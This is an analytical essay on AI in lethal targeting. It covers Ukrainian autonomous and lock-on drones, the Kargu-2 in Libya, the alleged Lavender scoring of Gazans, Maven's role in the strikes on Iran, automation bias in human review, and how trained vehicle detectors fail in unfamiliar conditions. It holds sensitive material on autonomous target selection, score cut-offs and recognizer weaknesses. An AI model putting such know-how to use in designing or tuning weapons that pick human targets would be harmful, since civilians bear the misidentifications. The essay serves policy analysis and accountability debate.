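Ukraine uses AI guidance widely because it works. CSIS found that it raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Hitting a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. That figure doesn't show how many strikes there were,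 but the technology is clearly well past the experimental stage. LB.ua (2026) counts more than 70 types of AI and machine-vision systems that Ukrainian forces use to attack targets.

The announcement was about a trial that the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Each of seven companies had to fly a drone for two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six succeeded in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

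The ministry added that a human still decides, but the English and Ukrainian versions of its statement differ on what the human decides. In the English version, a human makes "the decision to carry out a strike". In the Ukrainian version, which Censor.NET's *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували дрони з ШІ-донаведенням* reproduces, the human decides on *zastosuvannia* ("use"), and LB.ua translates the sentence as a decision to employ AI. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that soldiers will decide whether to use the guidance function on particular missions. A soldier could switch the function on for a mission without picking a target. The trial rules, in the Ukrainian version, also required the drone to "detect" the vehicle before locking on to it. Whether the pilot or the software finds the vehicle matters little on a test range with only one, but on a road with ten it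 determines which crew the drone attacks.

Some Ukrainian drones seem to go further than lock-on guidance. Experts told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets by themselves after being launched towards a designated area (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine could send hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". His description would fit an autonomous weapon unless a person approves each target over a radio link, and he did not say whether anyone does.

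CSIS's earlier study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own. That may have been true when its researchers did their interviews, but Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has since said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. One expert told UNN that it was too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons. To show that operators would still be needed, the expert described a drone that loses contact with its operator near the target and starts "searching for and identifying it independently". That drone could still be a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator had a particular target in mind, but it would be autonomous under the ICRC's definition if the operator knew only that there were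 Russian vehicles in the area.

Nobody watching from the ground could tell a drone with lock-on guidance from one that selects its own target. Hindustan Times notes that an agreement allowing the first and banning the second would depend on evidence like the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia, which investigators would probably recover only after a strike. An army could encrypt the data to hide what its drones did. According to Euromaidan Press, the autonomous Molniya that Ukraine intercepted carried a circuit meant to destroy the drone if anybody opened it.

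### The test near Bakhmut

Software may already have selected human targets in Ukraine two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Ukrainian forces tested ten autonomous drones against Russian soldiers, according to a report published on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Once someone had switched on their "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly attacked without human oversight. They killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz.

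The main source for this account is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that the drones lost their communications link and then relied on onboard AI to identify and attack targets, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Kokhanovskyy is well placed to know, but he may benefit from a reputation for making advanced drones. Small Wars Journal treats the test as unconfirmed. Unlike in the Zaporizhzhia case, there is no account of recovered hardware, so the number of deaths, the lack of human approval and the claim that software identified the soldiers all rest on testimony.

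Kokhanovskyy's own description also makes the test sound less like target selection than the headlines did. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area, he said. If that is literally true, the people who selected the area had a good idea of who would die there, as gunners do when they shell a wood full of soldiers. The software would have determined which drone hit which soldier, and when. But "everything" is worrying because the usual argument for giving a weapon recognition software, which shells don't need, is that it can spare some people. It isn't clear whether these drones would have spared a farmer, a medic or a surrendering soldier, or what target profile they used.

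### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Before the Bakhmut test, people had already described an attack in Libya as the first killing by an autonomous drone. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting from a year earlier, in which the Tripoli government's forces pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down the troops and their supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge, and said that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

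Newspapers around the world went somewhat further than the panel had, reporting that a robot had hunted people for the first time. The panel's report did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It also did not explain how the panel knew that the drones had been attacking autonomously, even though an operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by radio. Later in 2021, the head of STM, which makes the drone, said it could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying this, and its earlier marketing had advertised autonomous operation.

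The missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia show that no operator was in radio contact. A Kargu-2 has a radio link whether or not anybody uses it, so a wreck found in the desert doesn't show which mode the drone was in. It is plausible that the Kargu-2 could choose its own targets, but this case is weak evidence that it did.

### What people settled in each case

| Case | What people settled | What was left to the software |
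|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station, the time of launch and the kinds of object to attack | Probably which object to attack; the flight there and the final approach |
| Ukrainian strikes with lock-on guidance | The particular vehicle | Following it and steering the last stretch |
| Test near Bakhmut, around mid-2024 | The area, the time and the switch to autonomous mode | Reportedly, which soldiers to attack |
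| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | At least which forces to pursue, and perhaps each target | Unknown: perhaps which vehicles to attack, perhaps only steering |

In a lock-on strike, "people" means an operator who can see the vehicle. In Zaporizhzhia, it means the operators, who chose the petrol station, and the developers, who chose what the model would recognise.

In both Zaporizhzhia and the Bakhmut test, the people who chose the area had a fair idea of what the drones would find because it was small. Later reports describe much wider searches. On 29 October 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that a Russian drone could fly along a road, examine whatever its camera picked up and attack a lorry or a fuel tanker, according to Glavcom's *Росія почала застосовувати дрони, які самі знаходять цілі*. He also described a drone that follows a railway until it finds a train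 and then attacks the locomotive, according to Новини.LIVE's *Флеш*. He said that drones could also recognise a warehouse from its appearance and the lorries parked near it.

Beskrestnov said dozens of Molniyas with such technology were attacking near Zaporizhzhia each day. That figure probably mixes drones that select targets with drones that only navigate by camera, because he discussed the two together. One of his examples, a drone from Crimea that hit a particular object in a Ukrainian port, shows navigation more than selection. The road and railway searches show selection more clearly, because whoever launches a drone along 30 kilometres of road can't know which lorry will be on it or whether that lorry will be carrying ammunition or food.

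## Systems that recommend targets for a person to approve

A decision-support system proposes targets, and a person must approve each one before a crew attacks it with an ordinary bomb or missile. A drone that searches a road for lorries attacks without that approval. Because a person approves each target, decision-support systems fall outside the usual definitions of autonomous weapons. But if that person approves nearly everything, the software is in effect choosing the targets.

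*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees, and describes a later shift to models trained on data. It also argues that critics should specify whether software has an advisory, recommendatory or executory role. Software that counts the vehicles in a satellite image has an advisory role, while software that ranks those vehicles for bombing has a recommendatory one. The trained drone in the workshop example has an executory role because it also carries out the attack.

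Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that systems that recommend targets and systems that attack without human approval both match data against a target profile, and work alike until force is used. An army could turn a system that recommends targets into one that attacks them by removing the approval step.

### How a ranking becomes a list of targets

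A ranking needs a score and a cut-off. To score people, developers give a model the records of known militants, and the model learns which features those records share. It then rates everyone else by how closely they match. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, reports that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described such a "target machine" in a 2021 book under a pen name. In the book's examples, a person's rating could rise for changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

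The score alone puts nobody on a list. Somebody has to decide how high it must be. Suppose a model has scored a large population, and we somehow know who the militants really are:

| Cut-off | People above it | Militants among them | Others among them | Share wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 30% |

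In an invented example, lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 doubles the list from 10,000 to 20,000 people and raises the share who are not militants from 10 to 30 percent. Half of the 10,000 people added are not militants. Accuracy measured at one cut-off is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at a lower one.

The model can't determine the right cut-off, because that depends on how many civilians its users are willing to risk killing to reach one more militant. That is a human choice, and probably the most important one in the process. But whoever sets the cut-off doesn't choose a particular person to target, much like a commander who orders a weapon to hit any tank of a certain model in a certain valley.

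### Lavender

Israel's Lavender is the best-known system alleged to work this way. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

In earlier wars, before marking somebody for assassination, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas, find his home and establish when he was there. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank, and the old procedure was too slow for tens of thousands of names. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that about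 90 percent had been marked correctly. The army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale.

Until then, Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. Afterwards, the officers said, they had to treat its output more or less as an order, and nobody required them to look at the intelligence behind it. If that is right, an administrative decision turned an aid into something close to a target selector without anyone having to change the code.

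One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He only checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still depended on an assessment of civilian harm, but two officers said the army had set a general allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

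B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The voice check would pass all of these men, so the officer's approval did not depend on whether they were militants.

Such a short check is appealing because it saves so much time. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour per name, the same list would take more than 18 years.

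If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets. He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine started flagging police officers and civil defence workers. The 90 percent figure came from a sample that did not cover people added later by a lower threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

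The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether somebody is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm.

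The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the Israeli colonel who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but he too insisted that people make the decisions. The claim about directives is easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony, because an army can formally require an independent examination but tolerate a 20-second check in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also treats the two accounts as at least partly compatible.

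The officers are anonymous, so it is hard for outsiders to check what they said. The claim that the army had a scoring system seems well supported, because the colonel described one in his lecture and the officers did too. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work. It is believable, because other officers also said that reviewers checked only whether the target was male or female, but records of how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected would be much better evidence.

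Three officers also said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants marked by Lavender. (In its statement, the military said that the clear majority of its munitions were guided.) If the officers are right, software picked the person, and the weapon that killed him could not find a target on its own. A treaty that regulated only what a weapon does after activation would not cover such a strike.

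### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts intelligence from well over a hundred sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works in public demonstrations. Computer-vision models find a possible target in satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around it. A user selects the target, and a second algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike from the same screen.

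CSIS argues that this can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, analysts could work about 33 times faster without spending less time analysing each target. But in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people with Maven matched one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, a hundredfold reduction in staff. These figures are too rough to prove much, but the difference between 33 and 100 suggests that the software also took over some of the analysis. CSIS gives no error rate for either cell.

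The United States used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Manson (2026) reported in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS puts the number at more than 1,000 and calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By 9 April, the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the scale and pace of the operations were new, but that militaries had been bringing AI into targeting for years.

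A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This figure doesn't measure how long people spent deciding on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners could have chosen fixed sites, such as missile bases, long before the war.

The software's contribution is much less clear than the number of targets hit. According to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, the Washington Post's sources said that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A source in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* said that Claude had a more modest role, mainly sifting and summarising intelligence reports while people directed the targeting. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Manson that AI generated "points of interest" for analysts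 but did not make targeting decisions. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that his commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

All four statements could be true of the same system. They don't include the facts that would distinguish Maven from Lavender as the officers described it: how many of the 1,000 targets were first proposed by software, how long reviewers had, and how often they refused.

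The worst reported mistake of the campaign, a strike on a girls' school, does not settle whether these systems differ in kind from ordinary software either. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) puts the death toll at 175 or more. CBS News reported that the strike happened on the first day of the war and that the United States was likely responsible, but could not verify whether the military had used Claude in it. In March, Manson found no indication of whether AI had played a role. Crootof, a law professor, wrote in April that insufficient or inappropriate data had probably led to the strike. Bad data can also mislead people who choose targets without software.

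### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has time to check may accept a machine's recommendation without adequate scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. Crootof's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. She writes that the ship's combat system labelled the airliner a fighter and that the crew accepted the label despite contrary data. But the US Navy's investigation concluded that the system had worked as designed. It had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported a descent, and the investigators pointed to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. On that account, the crew misread accurate data from the system, which makes the case a poor example of automation bias.

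In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested more than 500 people in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a quick series of photographs marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the photographs again without its mark, and had to say which it had been and whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgment in most cases. The share of correct answers fell from about 70 percent to about half, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

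The participants were not trained analysts and had only their own memory to check the robot against, so deferring to it was not foolish if they thought its memory was better. The experiment is therefore quite a good model of an officer who has 20 seconds to judge a target from a name and a voice, but a poor model of an analyst with a full file.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help reviewers, although a short course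 could make them trust the system too much.

The limited checking of Lavender's targets that the officers described was probably due more to army policy than to automation bias. They said the army had decided that more checking was not worth the time. B. defended the policy, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Better training would do little for reviewers whose instructions are to check only that the target is male.

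### Does approval keep the software a tool?

Both militaries say these systems are tools. Hawkins said of the AI in the Iran campaign, "that is exactly what they are, tools", and the Israeli statement describes its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". On this view, a recommendation, like a map, has no effect until a person acts on it. People also decided how the recommendations were used. In the officers' account of Lavender, commanders chose to target junior militants, accepted a 10 percent error rate and demanded more names. One officer told Abraham that, because the pace of attacks had dropped, he had added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord" to a system that tracked targets to their homes.

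Opponents reply that approving a target does not amount to selecting it. If a reviewer would have approved whichever man appeared next on the screen, the reviewer did not select this one. Manson quotes a similar argument from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, that such systems make the line between recommending a strike and carrying it out "dangerously thin". Bo also questions how much real control people keep over such decisions, even when they are formally in the loop.

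The opponents seem right about selection. If an army replaced the 20-second reviewers with software that discarded every target with a female voice, the same people would die, except where a voice was misheard. This system would look very much like an autonomous weapon covering a whole territory, with people choosing the category and the cut-off while software picks the individuals. It would be strange if bringing back the reviewers, with the same instructions, changed whether people or software selected the targets.

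But this does not refute everything in the tool view. The commanders' choices remain human choices whether or not the reviewers add anything, and so does the decision to give reviewers so little to do. The Lavender allegations undermine the inference that if a person approved a target, a person selected it. This is also why many diplomats and lawyers ask for meaningful human control, not just a human somewhere in the process.

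### What approval has to include

The comparison with and without reviewers suggests a test of whether a reviewer's judgment helps determine who is attacked. It does if, when someone on the list is actually a civilian, the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing and the strike would then be stopped. Otherwise the approval is a formality, even if the reviewer gives it sincerely.

To pass the test, a reviewer first needs information that does not come from the software. If Lavender marks a man because his phone once belonged to a militant, a reviewer who finds the same phone record in the file has only confirmed that the software read it correctly. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts and commanders must understand how a model arrived at a target and how certain it is. They should also corroborate the identification with other intelligence, such as phone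 signals or human sources. Lavender reportedly already relied on phone data, so another phone signal might not be independent enough.

The reviewer also needs time to use that information, and how much depends on what has to be confirmed. A reviewer may need only a few seconds to confirm a tank in one of Maven's yellow boxes, because the tank is visible. Confirming that a man belongs to Hamas's military wing takes longer, because membership can't be seen or heard. The same 20 seconds could therefore be enough for a human choice about the tank but far too short for one about the man. The decision about the tank may also take longer if there are houses behind it.

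The reviewer must also be able to refuse a target in practice. A refusal has to stop the strike, at least until somebody produces better evidence, and it must not count against the reviewer. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and a reviewer with a quota to fill will find it hard to act on a doubt. An officer told Abraham that when an attack fell through, another 36,000 targets were waiting. Refusing one target would have done little to slow the campaign, but it could still have saved the people in the targeted house.

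An army could measure whether its approvals meet this standard. Airports sometimes insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether security staff notice them. A targeting unit could likewise add the names of known civilians to a training list and record how many its reviewers reject. If the reviewers approve nearly all of these names, they are not choosing the targets.

A decision can meet the standard and still be wrong. In August 2021, American operators watched a car in Kabul on live video for hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People made the decision to strike, and they could have held fire. Crootof attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes.

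The standard would also limit how fast an army could attack. A cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts has 240 working hours a day. If it had to approve 1,000 new targets a day, with one reviewer per target and no other duties, each target would get about 14 minutes. To give each target an hour, the cell would need 84 people or a shorter list.

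## What changes when targeting rules are learned from data

Even a reviewer who has 14 minutes per target needs to know how often the software behind the list is wrong. That is hard to know for a trained model, and some people think this difficulty sets AI apart from ordinary tools more than target selection does. They argue that nobody wrote the criterion a trained model applies, so nobody can simply read it. One advantage of this argument over the one based on target selection is that it doesn't imply a landmine is more than a tool.

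### Reading a rule and testing a model

The rule-based drone from the workshop example attacks any object that is between five and nine metres long and at least 30 degrees warmer than the ground. An engineer can find many of its mistakes from the rule alone. The drone may attack a six-metre bakery van that has just been driven, and it will miss a tank that has stood overnight with its engine off. On a summer afternoon, when the road surface reaches 50 degrees, a vehicle would have to reach 80 to match the rule, so the drone will probably miss most of the trucks on the road.

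Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, calls computer commands "maximally concrete", a term he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Anyone who understands a maximally concrete rule also knows how to apply it.

In the trained drone, the target profile is spread across many numbers, possibly millions. The model combines them with the pixel values of an image, layer by layer, to produce a score for "military truck". An engineer can print out every number, but usually no single one stands for a gun turret or a canvas roof, and reading them all would not reveal whether the bakery van will score 0.2 or 0.9. To find out, the engineer has to run pictures of bakery vans through the model. A test on 10,000 pictures gives scores only for those pictures, so the engineer still has to judge whether the next van will look enough like them.

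The contrast is weaker for large programs. Schieman notes that a computer's operating system can have about 100 million lines of code. Reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would take almost 14 working years. Although people can check a short targeting rule line by line, nobody checks all the software around it that way.

Even with the shortest rule, an engineer can tell from reading it which vehicles match, but not how many of them will drive down a particular road.

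### How many of the selected vehicles are civilian

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 20 of them are military. A detector finds 95 percent of the military vehicles, which is 19, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 980, which is about 20. It classifies about 98 percent of all the vehicles correctly. But if a drone attacks whatever the detector flags, about half its targets will be civilian.

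Now suppose that new conditions, such as snow or unfamiliar makes of lorry, raise the false-alarm rate from 2 to 6 percent:

| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 6% |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | About 20 of 980 | About 59 of 980 |
| Share of selections that are civilian | About half | About three in four |

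These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon. The share of selections that are civilian depends as much on the mix of traffic as on the detector. On a supply route where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same detector would find 190 of them in familiar conditions and wrongly flag 16 civilian vehicles, so only about 8 percent of its selections would be civilian.

The arithmetic is the same for a trained model, a handwritten heat rule or a human sentry. But users of a trained model know less about which false-alarm rate applies. With the heat rule, an engineer can say in advance what would raise the rate, such as more delivery vans or colder ground. With a trained model, the rate may depend on some feature of the pictures that nobody thought to vary in testing.

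A local test could restore much of that knowledge. Among 200 civilian vehicles from the new area, a detector with a 2 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about four, and one with a 6 percent rate would flag about 12. That difference is usually large enough for testers to notice that something has changed. But somebody first has to collect and label pictures of 200 vehicles from that area, which may be behind enemy lines.

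### How trained models fail in unfamiliar conditions

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested what a network learns from radar images using MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten types of military vehicle that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. The network identified the correct type 99.1 percent of the time. Shaya then trained and tested it on the same images with the middle blanked out, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin border of ground. It still identified the correct type 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

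The ground differed in some way between vehicle types, and the network could use that difference to tell them apart. No engineer would have written a rule that identifies a tank by the grass next to it. Researchers had known about this weakness in MSTAR since 2004, but the 99 percent score does not show it.

He also tested a newer set of images of 40 civilian vehicle models. After training on images from two simple scenes, the network correctly classified 96.8 percent of other images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent of images from a factory, a city and a wood. When he blanked out everything except the vehicle in both training and testing, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8 percent. The background had therefore contributed to the errors, but most of the drop must have had some other cause.

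The test required telling 40 models apart. Many weapons would have an easier task, such as telling a military truck from a civilian one, so a drone's detector would probably lose less accuracy in a new place. Shaya also worked alone, mostly with one kind of network, and his paper is a preprint. But the test does show that a network can score near 97 percent in one place and fail in another.

Another of Shaya's experiments is more worrying for weapons. He trained the network on images of 30 of the 40 vehicle models from both a low and a steep radar angle, and of the other ten from only the low angle. When he tested it on those ten from the steep angle, it was right 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when it had been trained on no steep images of any model. In almost nine cases out of ten, it labelled the vehicle as one of the 30 models in its steep-angle training images, whereas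 random guessing would have done so three times out of four. A user would have thought the network worked at that angle, because it identified those 30 reasonably well. A weapon whose network had the same fault could label a civilian lorry as a known type of military truck, with nothing in its output to show that the lorry was unfamiliar.

Shaya suggests a remedy for this fault. The angle of a radar image is always known, so software can compare it with the angles in the training data and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This is a handwritten rule added to a learned one, and it won't help with changes that nobody records, such as a new kind of roof rack.

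More general methods try to measure how far a new image is from the training data, but their results aren't always stable. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared four instances of a radar-recognition model, selected from 50. With one setting of the method, the share of the same 1,345 images marked as outliers ranged from 48 to 92 percent across the four, even though the models were, on average, very good at classifying those images. The four may not be typical of the 50. Still, an army that relied on such warnings could get them far more often from one model than from another that did equally well on an ordinary test.

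Models trained only on civilian images also do badly on military ones. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of new footage, which included tanks and armoured vehicles in snow and rain. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify which vehicles were military. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. None scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air, which is roughly what a drone's camera shows at a distance.

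Some of those scores were low for a harmless reason, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. The study also provides little evidence about models that an army has trained on its own pictures, and its researchers conclude that such training is still crucial. But it does show that extra training can improve a learned rule in one setting and worsen it in another. After Liezenga and colleagues trained the detectors further on drone footage of Chinese cities, one detector's score on images from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on images from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. They could only suggest possible causes, whereas an engineer can often trace how a new line in a handwritten program broke something else.

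Militaries have met the same problem in the field. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. The models also did poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Changing the camera can be enough to lower performance. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a detector trained on images from one thermal camera system scored 0.459 on images from a second system, while a detector trained on the second system's images scored 0.690.

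Developers can recover some of the loss. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used generative AI to make labelled aerial images in the style of a new place. Detectors trained on these images scored 4 to 23 percent better there than detectors trained only on images from the original place. Developers can do this only if they know where the weapon will be used next. It is also harder to prepare when nobody understands why detectors lose accuracy in new regions, and *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks can't diagnose this systematically.

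In an older, much-retold test, engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days with US Marines training a system to recognise people. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot that carried it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and another walked behind fir branches, according to Business Insider's account of a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Crootof quotes Scharre as saying the tricks were "sufficient to break the algorithm".

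The test is old, and newer detectors might well notice a Marine walking disguised as a fir tree. A handwritten rule is also easy to fool once an enemy knows it. But the Marines fooled this system without knowing its criterion, by behaving in ways that its makers had probably not thought to include in the training data.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Defenders of the tool view can reply that ordinary software also fails in ways its makers did not expect. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot dates from the 1970s, and people had written its criteria for classifying targets. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* lists these as an object's speed, trajectory, altitude and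 response to a radio identification signal.

The battery's software classified the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as an incoming anti-radar missile. FlightGlobal reported that a Royal Air Force investigation found the aircraft's identification equipment had failed unnoticed. The battery was also working alone because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. The investigators thought the criteria for anti-radar missiles were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and the Tornado had met them as it came down to land.

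The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the shoot-downs generally involved a complex chain of failures, often with too little data to establish the exact causes. The radio identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. The Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the US Army had trained crews to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

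This is the same problem as with the 20 military vehicles, but with a far more lopsided mix. Sixty Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen at least once. None of this required a trained model. In principle, someone could have read the criteria before the war and worked out how the software would classify a descending jet, but either nobody did or nobody acted on it in time.

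The shoot-downs therefore show that written rules do not make a weapon predictable. But because the rules were readable, investigators could afterwards identify the criteria the Tornado had met, and engineers could narrow them. If a drone that learned its targeting rules from data hits a bakery van, its developers can add a thousand pictures of bakery vans to the training data, but they would have to retest the whole model to find out whether it now fails to recognize trucks.

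Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that if Patriot batteries couldn't tell an aircraft from a missile, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". This remedy did not depend on knowing why the software had failed. An army can restrict a trained model in the same way, by limiting where it operates and what it may attack without human approval.

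### Predictable enough for what?

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on the laws of war, argues that machine learning makes a weapon less predictable, but not unpredictable "in a fundamental or total way". On this view, commanders should consider whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, and use less predictable weapons on fewer missions. In the article's example, an enemy headquarters has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone with recognition software would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians whose mops and telephone receivers it mistakes for rifles and pistols. The commander knows the drone makes these mistakes, but it is still the less harmful choice.

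The comparison with the bomb is fair, but the example gives the commander an error rate for this building, "three to five", which is the hardest thing to get with a trained model. The developers may have found in a test that the drone mistakes mops for rifles, but it might also mistake crutches or rolled-up posters for rifles, and nobody would know until it encountered some. A commander can estimate a bomb's effects from its blast radius and the number of people in the building, regardless of what they are carrying.

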